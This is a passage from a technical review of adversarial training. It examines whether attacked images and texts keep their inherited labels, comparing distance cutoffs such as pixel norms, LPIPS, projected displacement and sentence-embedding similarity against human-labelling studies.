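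The first term in the brackets comes from the slope of the true probability. If a seed is certainly a horse, that probability is at its maximum, where the slope is zero, so a small step barely lowers it. If a seed is only probably a horse, the slope is not zero, and the same step lowers the probability more. For perfectly clear seeds, q is 1, the first term is zero, and the bound no longer guarantees any noise. The argument therefore applies to a dataset whose labels are all correct only if some of its images are unclear.

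Another limitation is that the guaranteed noise grows with the radius only while the radius is small. With q = 0.8, no sampling error and the other constants set to 1 for illustration, the bound rises to 0.01 at ε = 0.2 and returns to zero at ε = 0.4. The theorem also assumes that the true probability curves upwards in every direction throughout the ball, a demanding condition for a function of thousands of pixel values.

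For a real classifier, Dong and colleagues subtract further terms for the distance between its predictions and the true probabilities. They prove that adversarial training makes this distance small if many training images lie close together, but photographs seldom do. When almost no image has another nearby, the theorem's error term is larger than 1, the largest distance possible between two sets of probabilities. The theorem then guarantees nothing, so the experiments are better evidence.

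### The link to robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shows little such overfitting. Label noise is a plausible cause, because networks that train long enough can memorise wrong labels, which makes them less accurate on new images.

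Dong and colleagues tested the idea without min-max training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, and then used ordinary training to fit a new network to the fixed results. The network clearly overfitted when the radius was large, such as 16/255, but not when it was trained on the unaltered images. As a control, they added random Gaussian noise instead, at radii up to 80/255 to make the test error comparable, and found no overfitting. They attribute the difference to the labels, since random noise does not push an image towards another class. But adversarial perturbations, unlike random noise, also contain regular patterns that a network can learn, so the control changes more than the labels.

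Two further observations fit the account. Overfitting disappeared when they trained only on images that an ensemble of models classified with high confidence, as the bound suggests it should for high-quality data. Overfitting also weakens at small radii. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where overfitting is severe at a radius of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

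Dong and colleagues then replaced the inherited labels. They first trained a defended model in the usual way, then used its prediction on each attacked image as part of that image's label when training a second model. On CIFAR-10, the new label was 80% the first model's prediction, made less confident, and 20% the inherited label. They chose these settings automatically, by how well the labels fitted held-out data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the best point in training and at the end.

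| Dataset and labels | Best | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, inherited labels | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 points |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted labels | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 points |
| CIFAR-100, inherited labels | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, adjusted labels | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 points |

The adjusted labels nearly removed the overfitting. But they would probably have helped even if every inherited label had been right, because a softened label gives a network less to memorise.

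Later work gives memorisation itself a larger role. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 defended models of each of several network designs and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong at their point of peak robust accuracy. They found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger one. If the images were mislabelled, a larger network should not be able to learn most of them before overfitting begins. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent the features that identify these images, and so memorise irrelevant detail instead. The result is evidence against faulty seeds, but weaker evidence against label noise from the attack, because an attack on a larger network produces different perturbed images.

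Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest for models. During training, robust accuracy on test images began to fall when robust accuracy on these hard images began to rise, while accuracy on the easy images stayed level. Removing hard images from the later part of training raised robust accuracy. In their mathematical model, a hard image is one close to the boundary between classes, and an attack increases its difficulty more than an easy image's.

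Images near a class boundary are also the most likely to lose their labels under attack, so memorisation and label noise may often concern the same images. An experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, is consistent with this. They selected the CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the normal perturbation. Training with a tenth of the perturbation on those images, or none, had almost no effect on the model's final robustness, and a suitable reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the remaining images made the model much less robust. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the inputs and the network's internal representations, but did not check whether the fully perturbed images still matched their labels.

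### A worked example with two features

The bound in the label-noise argument applies most directly to an ideal classifier, whose only boundary is the true class boundary. An attack on an ordinary model usually finds a mistake long before it gets near the true boundary. Adversarial training moves the model's boundary outwards, so later attacks get closer to the true boundary.

In a simple example, each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and its true class is the sign of x₁, regardless of x₂. The seed is (1, 0.1), so its true class is positive. A model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

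Under l-infinity distance, the most efficient attack moves every value by the same amount d, each in the direction that lowers the score. This reduces the score by d(|w₁| + |w₂|), so the answer is about to flip when

$$d = \frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2}{|w_1| + |w_2|}$$

The table applies the formula to three models, which could be successive versions from a retraining loop. The nearest fooling input lies just beyond the point shown.

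| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score of the seed | Distance d | Point reached | True class there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 2 | 2/11, about 0.18 | (0.82, −0.08) | Positive |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 0.55 | (0.45, −0.45) | Positive |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | (0, 0.1) | On the boundary |

The model with weights (1, 10) relies mostly on the irrelevant feature, x₂, and a small change fools it. The model with weights (1, 1) relies on x₂ less, and the attack has to move the input three times as far. Both generated examples are still positive, so their inherited labels are right, and training on them teaches the model to ignore x₂. The model with weights (1, 0) follows the true rule exactly. An attack can make it answer "negative" only by making x₁ negative, which changes the true class, so every success that the loop records against this model is a labelling error.

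A cutoff of 0.6 sorts these examples correctly. It keeps the ones at 0.18 and 0.55 and discards everything that fools the perfect model. The loop then finds no new examples to train on, which is correct because the perfect model needs no more training. A cutoff of 0.3 also removes the bad examples, but it discards the useful one at 0.55 as well, so this seed can't help train the model with weights (1, 1) any further.

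Without a cutoff, training can damage the perfect model. Suppose the attack may move each value by up to 1.2. It changes the seed to (−0.2, 0.1), which is truly negative but inherits the label "positive". The model gives this input a probability of 0.45 of being positive. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size of 1, adds (1 − 0.45) times the input to the weights:

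$$(1,\,0) + 0.55 \times (-0.2,\; 0.1) = (0.89,\; 0.055)$$

The model now uses the irrelevant feature. Its nearest fooling input is the point (0.05, −0.85), at a distance of 0.895/0.945, or about 0.95, and the true class there is still positive. One wrong label has given a perfect model a real weakness. Clean examples in the same batch would push the weights back, but each further round would add more wrong labels of the same kind, because the loop selects for them.

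We can place the cutoff between 0.55 and 1.0 only because we know the true rule in this example. For photographs, nobody can write that rule down, and the safe distance differs from one seed to the next. Even in this example, the true class changes at a distance of 0.3 from a seed at (0.3, 0.1), so a cutoff of 0.6 would allow mislabelled examples.

### Images that mislead people

If real models behave like the toy ones, perturbations generated against a defended network should change what people see more often than perturbations of the same size generated against an ordinary network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this directly in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

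They used ImageNet photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, and generated perturbations with four ResNet50 networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at l2 limits of 1.0, 3.0 and 10.0. For each photograph, they made one perturbation that pushed the network away from the correct category and eight that each pushed it towards a different wrong one. They repeated this for a range of l2 limits on the perturbation, up to 50.

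They then recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each trial showed one image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen with nine category buttons in random positions. Each image in the analysis was seen by at least two people. The researchers corrected the results for each person's rate of careless errors, which they measured using simple shapes.

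Most of the findings in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* concern an l2 distance of 30. The photographs have 150,528 values, so this is a typical change of about 0.08 per value on a 0 to 1 scale, or 20 on a 0 to 255 scale. Random noise of that size hardly affects people's accuracy. The paper's supplement gives an error rate of 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% on clean photographs. The median distance between two natural photographs is about 132.

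Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network also had little effect on people. But in about 90% of trials with perturbations from the network trained at 3.0, people no longer chose the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against a chance rate of about 11%. Mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category, at the same distance, had no such effect.

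The 90% figure includes ambiguous images as well as changed ones, because people who could not tell what they saw still had to press one of the nine buttons. The 60% figure is better evidence that the class had changed, since confused people would seldom choose the category the researchers had picked. In a test at an l2 distance of 20, the effect was about as strong when people had up to 800 milliseconds to look, so short viewing does not explain the result.

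Dunn and colleagues similarly found that people labeling generated digits agreed with the requested digit less often when the images had fooled a provably robust classifier.

The study measured much larger changes than adversarial training normally uses. The network that misled people most had trained with a limit of 3.0, a tenth of the distance at which the 90% figure applies, so the study does not show that 90% of that network's own training examples had wrong labels. It does show that the same distance can be safe for examples made against one model and unsafe for examples made against another. A cutoff chosen for an undefended model may therefore be too loose once the model has been retrained.

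More adversarial training did not always make the images more misleading. Images from the network trained at 3.0 disrupted people's answers more than images from the one trained at 1.0, as expected from the toy example, but also somewhat more than images from the one trained at 10.0. The researchers tested only one network design.

### Robust in some directions only

In the toy example, training ends with a model that has exactly the true boundary, but real defended networks don't match the true boundary exactly. Gaziv and colleagues found that people were misled as often as a separately trained network of the same kind only when the perturbation was about twice as large. At the distances in between, many images fool the network without changing people's answers.

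The same situation arises if the toy example gains a third feature, x₃, that has no bearing on the class and that earlier attacks never changed. A model with weights (1, 0, 10) has learned to ignore x₂. For the seed (1, 0.1, 0.1), the nearest fooling input is again at 2/11, or about 0.18, and its inherited label is right. Attacks that change only x₁ and x₂ still find only inputs whose class has changed, at distances of 2 or more. The same model can therefore yield correctly or incorrectly labeled examples, depending on which features the attack changes.

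Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that real networks have many such neglected directions. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images confidently classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than the photographs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because people also recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures that no photograph collection contains.

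Useful examples remain even for very robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the attack fooled it on 2,629 test images. The researchers counted 1,902 of these that still showed the labelled class and 727 that did not, although the same limit of 8/255 applied to all of them.

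## Distance cutoffs for images

The usual limit of 8/255 did not separate good examples from bad ones in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers can still choose the limit's size, how to apply it and which distance to measure, and each choice affects the labels in the training set.

### Projection and rejection

With projection, PGD applies the cutoff during the search by moving any image that leaves the allowed ball around its seed back into it, so every result is within the limit. With rejection, the search runs without a limit, and developers discard any finished example that is too far from its seed.

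Suppose the limit is 8/255, and the model's nearest mistake is 3/255 from one seed and 12/255 from another. An attack with projection returns one example for each seed. The first usually ends up near the limit, well past the nearest mistake, because the attack keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps. The model still classifies the second correctly, though with less confidence. A search with no distance limit that stops at the first mistake returns one image at 3/255 and one at 12/255, and the cutoff discards the image at 12/255.

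Rejecting examples beyond the cutoff produces a smaller training set than projection does. The set contains only examples the model misclassifies, all from the seeds on which it is weakest, and it shrinks as the model improves because more searches end beyond the cutoff. Projection supplies an example for every seed however strong the model becomes, but most of these examples lie at the edge of the ball, where the label is least certain.

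Whether the cutoff rejects a seed also depends on how close the search stays to it. A careless search may find a mistake at 15/255 when there was one at 3/255, and the cutoff then rejects a seed that could have been useful for training. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, reduced this problem by starting with a tight cap on the size of the change. After each step they multiplied the cap by 1.03 and added 0.1, until the classifier made the mistake they wanted. Raising the cap faster leads to a mistake sooner, but the change is usually larger.

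*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) compares ordinary adversarial training with friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest example that still fools the model, both with a limit of 8/255. On a small network, ResNet-18, the friendly method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.39% to 79.54% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 28.40% to 22.97%. On a larger WideResNet, it lowered accuracy under attack from 45.52% to 24.17% and did not improve clean accuracy. Rejection after a search that stops at the first mistake would probably reduce robustness in a similar way, since it also leaves out the hardest points in the ball.

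### The gap between classes

One way to justify a radius is to measure how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that such a dataset has a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after any change of up to r.

The classifier picks the class that contains the nearest image. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most r, to x′. By the triangle inequality,

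$$\text{dist}(x', \text{other class}) \;\ge\; 2r - r \;=\; r \;\ge\; \text{dist}(x', \text{own class})$$

so the nearest class is still the original one (apart from ties at exactly r).

Yang and colleagues then measured the l-infinity distances in four image collections. The last column shows half the smallest distance between training images, which is the largest r that the argument allows.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest r |
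|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

For SVHN, they first removed three of the 73,257 training images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture.

On CIFAR-10, the largest distance cutoff r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. If r is below that, no altered image can be within r of two seed images with different labels, so the labels inherited from the seeds never contradict each other. This rules out cases like the grey image that Mądry and colleagues described.

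Labels that agree with each other can still be wrong, because the measurement covers only images in the dataset. There are far more possible pictures of a dog than CIFAR-10 contains, so the nearest picture that people would call a dog may be much closer to a given cat than the nearest dog in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images while their measurements cover only a sample, but they expect images near a class boundary to be too rare to matter in the test sets. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, but an attack searches for those rare images.

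The gap between classes is also a poor guide to the best training radius. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* points out that an image can be closer to one from another class than to any from its own, even in a well-separated dataset. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the radius based on class separation. On two-dimensional toy data, the best radius was about twice that radius.

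### Lost labels at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether images keep their labels at 8/255 by having three members of the research team and GPT-4 classify them. Over several days, each person classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best model, and then the clean versions. They also rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 saw only the attacked images.

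The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called 39% of the 727 images that failed this test deceptive, meaning that most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

Their estimate that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their labels comes from a different calculation. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. Adding the average person's score on the other 2,629 images gives 90.46% accuracy on the full test set, or an error rate of about 10%. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set.

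The attack did not cause all of those errors. An accuracy of 90.46% means that people got about 64% of the 2,629 images right, which the paper describes as 25% lower than on the clean versions. People also misread between 11% and 15% of the clean versions, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or a proportion. That is enough to account for roughly a third of their errors or a little more. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

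The assumption about the other 7,371 images could push the estimate the other way, since people may have misread some that the model got right. The 10% is a rough figure because it comes from three raters, all from the team that made the model.

Far less is known about training images. Bartoldson and colleagues give only one example, the horse image described earlier, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

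Many people can see changes of 8/255, so the old argument that small changes are invisible cannot justify keeping the labels at this radius. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, some of them altered, and the participants recognised over 80% of the images altered by 8/255. But they did not have to name the bird, so the study did not test whether the changes made people misidentify it.

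If a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels, no model should score much above 90% on the CIFAR-10 test. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and their projected accuracy levelled off near 90%. The two estimates of the limit agree, but both are uncertain, and the projection extends far beyond any model they trained. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, while their best model took a little over 10²¹.

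The best models are still well below that limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues first among CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these tests, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026) gives the best result as 75.28%. Either way, the record has risen by less than two percentage points in two years. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a larger gain on the same network, from 76.36% to 78.21%, by adjusting its internal features after training. Those figures are for a 50-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

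Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, the list of invalid images comes from attacks on one model, and attacks on a different model would make different images invalid.

### Real changes that a model ignores

The examples so far fool a model while people still see the original class. The reverse can also happen: an attacker changes what people see, and the model's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. If f is the model and O is the label that people give, an altered input x* is an invariance-based example of the seed x within radius ε when

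$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The new human label must also be a real class, so a picture that people can't read does not count.

For example, a simple MNIST classifier can turn every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before classifying the image. This removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust under l-infinity. But an attacker can take a 1 and draw the extra strokes of a 4 in grey at 0.4. People see a 4, while the classifier removes the grey strokes and labels the image 1.

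Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images for ordinary robust models in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their automated attack took each of 100 MNIST test digits, found the closest match among training images of other digits after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

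Forty people then classified the images, mixed with untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. At a limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand-made one on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

About a fifth of the MNIST digits already had a new label at a distance of 0.3, even though the argument from class separation implies that labels should be safe up to about 0.37.

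Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified model by Zhang and colleagues (2019). The model is mathematically proven to classify 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples at 0.4, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing.

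These agreement rates follow almost directly from the labels. The model rarely changed its answer, so it disagreed with people on nearly every digit that the attack had changed (37% of the automated ones and 88% of the hand-made ones). The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even where that label has become wrong. Standard robust accuracy has the same defect, because it counts "3" as the correct answer for a 3 that has been redrawn as a 5.

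The 12% is a worst case because a person chose each edit to change the digit. An ordinary training attack is designed to increase the loss, so it would produce fewer such images.

A cutoff that is too wide teaches a model to ignore differences that change an image's class. If the nearest image of another class is 0.25 from a seed and the cutoff is 0.3, training rewards the model for giving that image the seed's label. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that models trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on images whose class had changed. Even those trained at small radii did worse than an undefended model. On digits changed within a limit of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did, although this comparison includes a few dozen images at most.

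All of these models scored 99% on clean digits, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so a network can score well with crude features that survive large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, but a poor one in handwriting generally. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits to weaken such clues. This improved agreement with people, but models trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

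Similar changes can be made to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and others that tried to train models to withstand larger changes, of 32/255. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible, so any l2 cutoff low enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes harmless noise.

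A better distance could avoid this choice, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled image from each class. The remedies below are therefore all approximations.

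### A radius for each image

The safe distance differs between images. The two seeds in the worked example changed class at 0.3 and 1.0. It is therefore natural to give each image its own radius.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, store a radius for every training image. During training, they raise it if the model resists an attack at a slightly larger radius and lower it if the model fails at the current one. They report better accuracy on clean images with a small loss of robustness. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the image's margin, the distance to the nearest point where the model makes a mistake. They train at that point, which pushes the model's boundary outwards.

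Both methods need extra attack steps to find each radius. A more serious weakness is that they measure the distance to the model's decision boundary, not to the point where a person would change the label. If a model already ignores a real difference between two classes, it resists attacks across that difference, and the radius grows further into the wrong class. Setting an upper limit on the radius limits this error, but the limit has to be chosen separately.

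Per-image radii probably work best for images near a class boundary, where a small perturbation is likely to change both the model's answer and people's answers. The experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues described earlier also suggests this, because they improved clean accuracy by reducing the perturbation only on the images that were easiest to flip.

### Perceptual distance

Pixel distances treat a change to a dog's face and a change to the sky behind it alike. A perceptual distance tries to measure how different two images look to a person. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations:

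$$d(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left( a^{l}_{hw}(x) - a^{l}_{hw}(x') \right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here l runs over the network's layers, and h and w run over the positions in a layer of height H_l and width W_l. The vector a holds the activations at one position, scaled to length 1. The weights w_l set how much each channel counts, and the researchers fitted them to people's judgements of which of two altered images looked closer to an original.

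Developers can use LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to project examples back within the cutoff or to reject those outside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) trained classifiers on examples kept within a perceptual distance limit, which also gave some robustness to other kinds of change.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, list the costs:

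- The distance comes from a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too, with images that it scores as close but that look different to people.
- The set of images within a given perceptual distance has an irregular shape, so projection is slow and only approximate.
- The method needs a large pre-trained network and, for the best versions, many human judgements of similarity. These are hard to collect where even experts can't easily say how alike two inputs are.

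The first drawback probably matters more for projection than for rejection. Projection uses the distance to limit the search, so the search can exploit the distance's errors, while rejection checks the distance only afterward, so nothing steers the search toward those errors. But rejection loses this advantage if the classifier under attack shares its weaknesses with the network that computes the distance.

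### Distance that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called projected displacement, which counts only movement towards other classes. For each seed x, they take 50 representative training images from every other class. The score of a perturbation δ is

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}$$

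where x̃ runs over those images, u is the direction from the seed to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ travels in that direction. A score of 1 means that the perturbation has gone halfway to an image of another class.

Suppose there is only one such image, 10 units east of the seed. A change of 6 units east scores 6/5 = 1.2, so a cutoff of 1 discards it. A change of 6 units north or west scores 0, so the cutoff keeps it. An ordinary l2 limit would treat all three changes the same.

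Projection is simple, because halving a perturbation halves its score. The researchers tested the measure on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 150 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog at different strengths. Both the measure and DreamSim, a recent perceptual distance, gave low scores to most of the corruptions and high scores to differences between photographs of different classes. No l-infinity limit could separate the two groups. This is an easy test, because attacks make much subtler changes than replacing one photograph with another.

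Muthukumar and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on six defended ImageNet models at 16/255, then projected the results to a score within their limit. Accuracy rose for all six models, from 25% to 32% for the strongest and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. Some of the rise may be real, if AutoAttack had changed the true classes of some images. But applying the limit after the attack has finished weakens the attack, and one that searched within the limit from the start would probably find more mistakes.

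ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each score compares the perturbation with 49,950 directions, and using more images per class would take more memory. Like the class-separation argument, the measure also relies on the training images to locate the other classes, so it can miss a change towards a kind of dog that those images don't include. The researchers used the measure only to test models and left training with it to future work.

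### Sparing the important parts of an image

Another approach keeps the pixel limit but forbids changes to the parts of the image that show its class. Redgrave and Czajka make a map of the important pixels. People can draw it, or a program can select the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the total size of a trained network's gradient. During training, the attack may change only the remaining pixels, by up to 8/255, but during testing it may change any pixel.

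The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, using program-generated maps and AutoAttack as the test. PART, an earlier method, does roughly the opposite by reducing the permitted change outside the important regions.

| Network and training method | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 74.39% | 62.14% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, important pixels spared | 82.34% | 72.40% | 35.10% |
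| ResNet-18, PART | 79.99% | 70.33% | 34.89% |
| WideResNet, ordinary adversarial training | 83.85% | 75.96% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet, important pixels spared | 86.07% | 75.73% | 36.50% |
| WideResNet, PART | 78.48% | 68.73% | 33.84% |

On the larger network, sparing the important pixels gained 2.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 9 points at 8/255. On ResNet-18 it improved every figure, but so did PART, which does nearly the opposite, and the two methods can't both be protecting the right pixels. The ordinary training they improved on reached only 28.40%, far below the 47.35% that Dong and colleagues reached with inherited labels, so the gains on ResNet-18 may be due more to a weak baseline than to the choice of pixels.

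The method also needs a map for every image, from people or from a second network, and the results depend on the source. On photographs of birds, a ResNet-50 trained with human maps had a clean accuracy of 52.28% and an accuracy under attack of 5.04% at 8/255, compared with 57.21% and 1.64% with program-made maps. The program often marked objects around the bird, such as a feeder, as important. Redgrave and Czajka measured only accuracy and did not check whether sparing these pixels preserved more labels.

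### Asking people instead

The most direct remedy is to drop the cutoff and have people check each example's label. Dunn and colleagues did this to test ImageNet classifiers. They altered the internal activations of an image generator, which can change the shape of a hill or the texture of a dog's coat. These edits change pixel values so much that a pixel-distance cutoff would have discarded most of the images.

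Five judges voted on the class of each image before and after it was altered, and the majority decided. For each combination of classifier and type of alteration, they looked at an average of about 192 unaltered images and rejected 53 because the generator had failed to draw the intended class. No distance cutoff can catch this fault, because it measures only how far an example has moved from its seed, not whether the seed's label is correct.

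Collecting votes is practical for testing, or for a loop that adds a few thousand examples per round, but not for training that makes new examples at every step. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so five votes on each would take 250,000 votes per pass through the data, and 25 million for the 100 passes that Redgrave and Czajka used.

Dunn and colleagues also describe a cheaper option: limit the size of the change and accept some wrong labels. A low cutoff discards valid examples, and a high one admits more whose class has changed. Since they already had the votes, they could count how many class-changing images each cutoff would admit for each classifier. Developers could set a cutoff by having people label a sample at several distances and choosing the largest distance with a tolerable error rate. They would need a new sample after each round of retraining, because attacks on a more robust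 model change what people see at shorter distances.

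## Distance cutoffs for text

An attack can change pixel values by tiny amounts, but every edit to a text is visible, and a word cannot be changed halfway from "good" to "bad". Researchers therefore ask whether the edited text still means the same thing. No formula measures meaning, so they limit one or more distances that roughly track changes in it.

### Three distances

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so "bubble" and "bybble" are 1 apart. For attacks that swap whole words, developers usually cap the share of words that may change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) caps it at 30% for news items averaging 44 words and 10% for film reviews averaging 208.

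The other two distances use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a passage, and a model learns these lists so that words with related uses get similar numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, u and v, by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that for embeddings of length 1 it also fixes the straight-line distance:

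$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

A minimum similarity defines a ball around the original, as with images, although only a few points in the ball correspond to actual words. A minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, 0.9 allows about 0.45, and 0.98 allows 0.2.

Attacks that swap synonyms usually compare the old and new words using counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler, which cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5%, accepts a new word if its similarity to the old one is at least 0.5.

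Many attacks also compare whole passages. A sentence encoder, such as the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), turns a passage into a single embedding that reflects the context as well as the swapped word. The longer the passage, the less one word changes its embedding, so a fixed threshold becomes looser. Morris (2020) notes in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that TextFooler deals with this by encoding only a 15-word window around each change.

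### One word can reverse a label

Edit distance is a poor measure of whether a text has kept its label. For example, the seed might be the positive review "The film is good".

| Generated text | Words added or replaced | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The film is not good | 1 | Negative |
| The film is bad | 1 | Negative |
| I enjoyed every minute | 4 | Positive |

A cutoff of one changed word keeps both reversals and discards the harmless paraphrase. A cutoff of four keeps all three. A cutoff on the number of changed words therefore can't keep the paraphrase, whose label is still correct, without also keeping the reversals.

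Real attacks can also produce examples whose inherited labels may be wrong. Morris and colleagues give the example of a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", which BERT classified as negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT then classified the review as positive with 99.8% confidence. A person could reasonably read the new version as mild praise, but its inherited label is still "negative".

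A cutoff on sentence similarity, which is meant to reflect meaning, can still accept an edit that reverses it. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Changing "good" to "tasty" instead gives 0.89, so any threshold that accepts this odd but positive version also accepts the negative one. Herel and colleagues attribute this to training encoders largely by predicting text from its surroundings. Words with opposite meanings appear in the same surroundings, so they end up with similar embeddings.

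### Choosing thresholds by asking people

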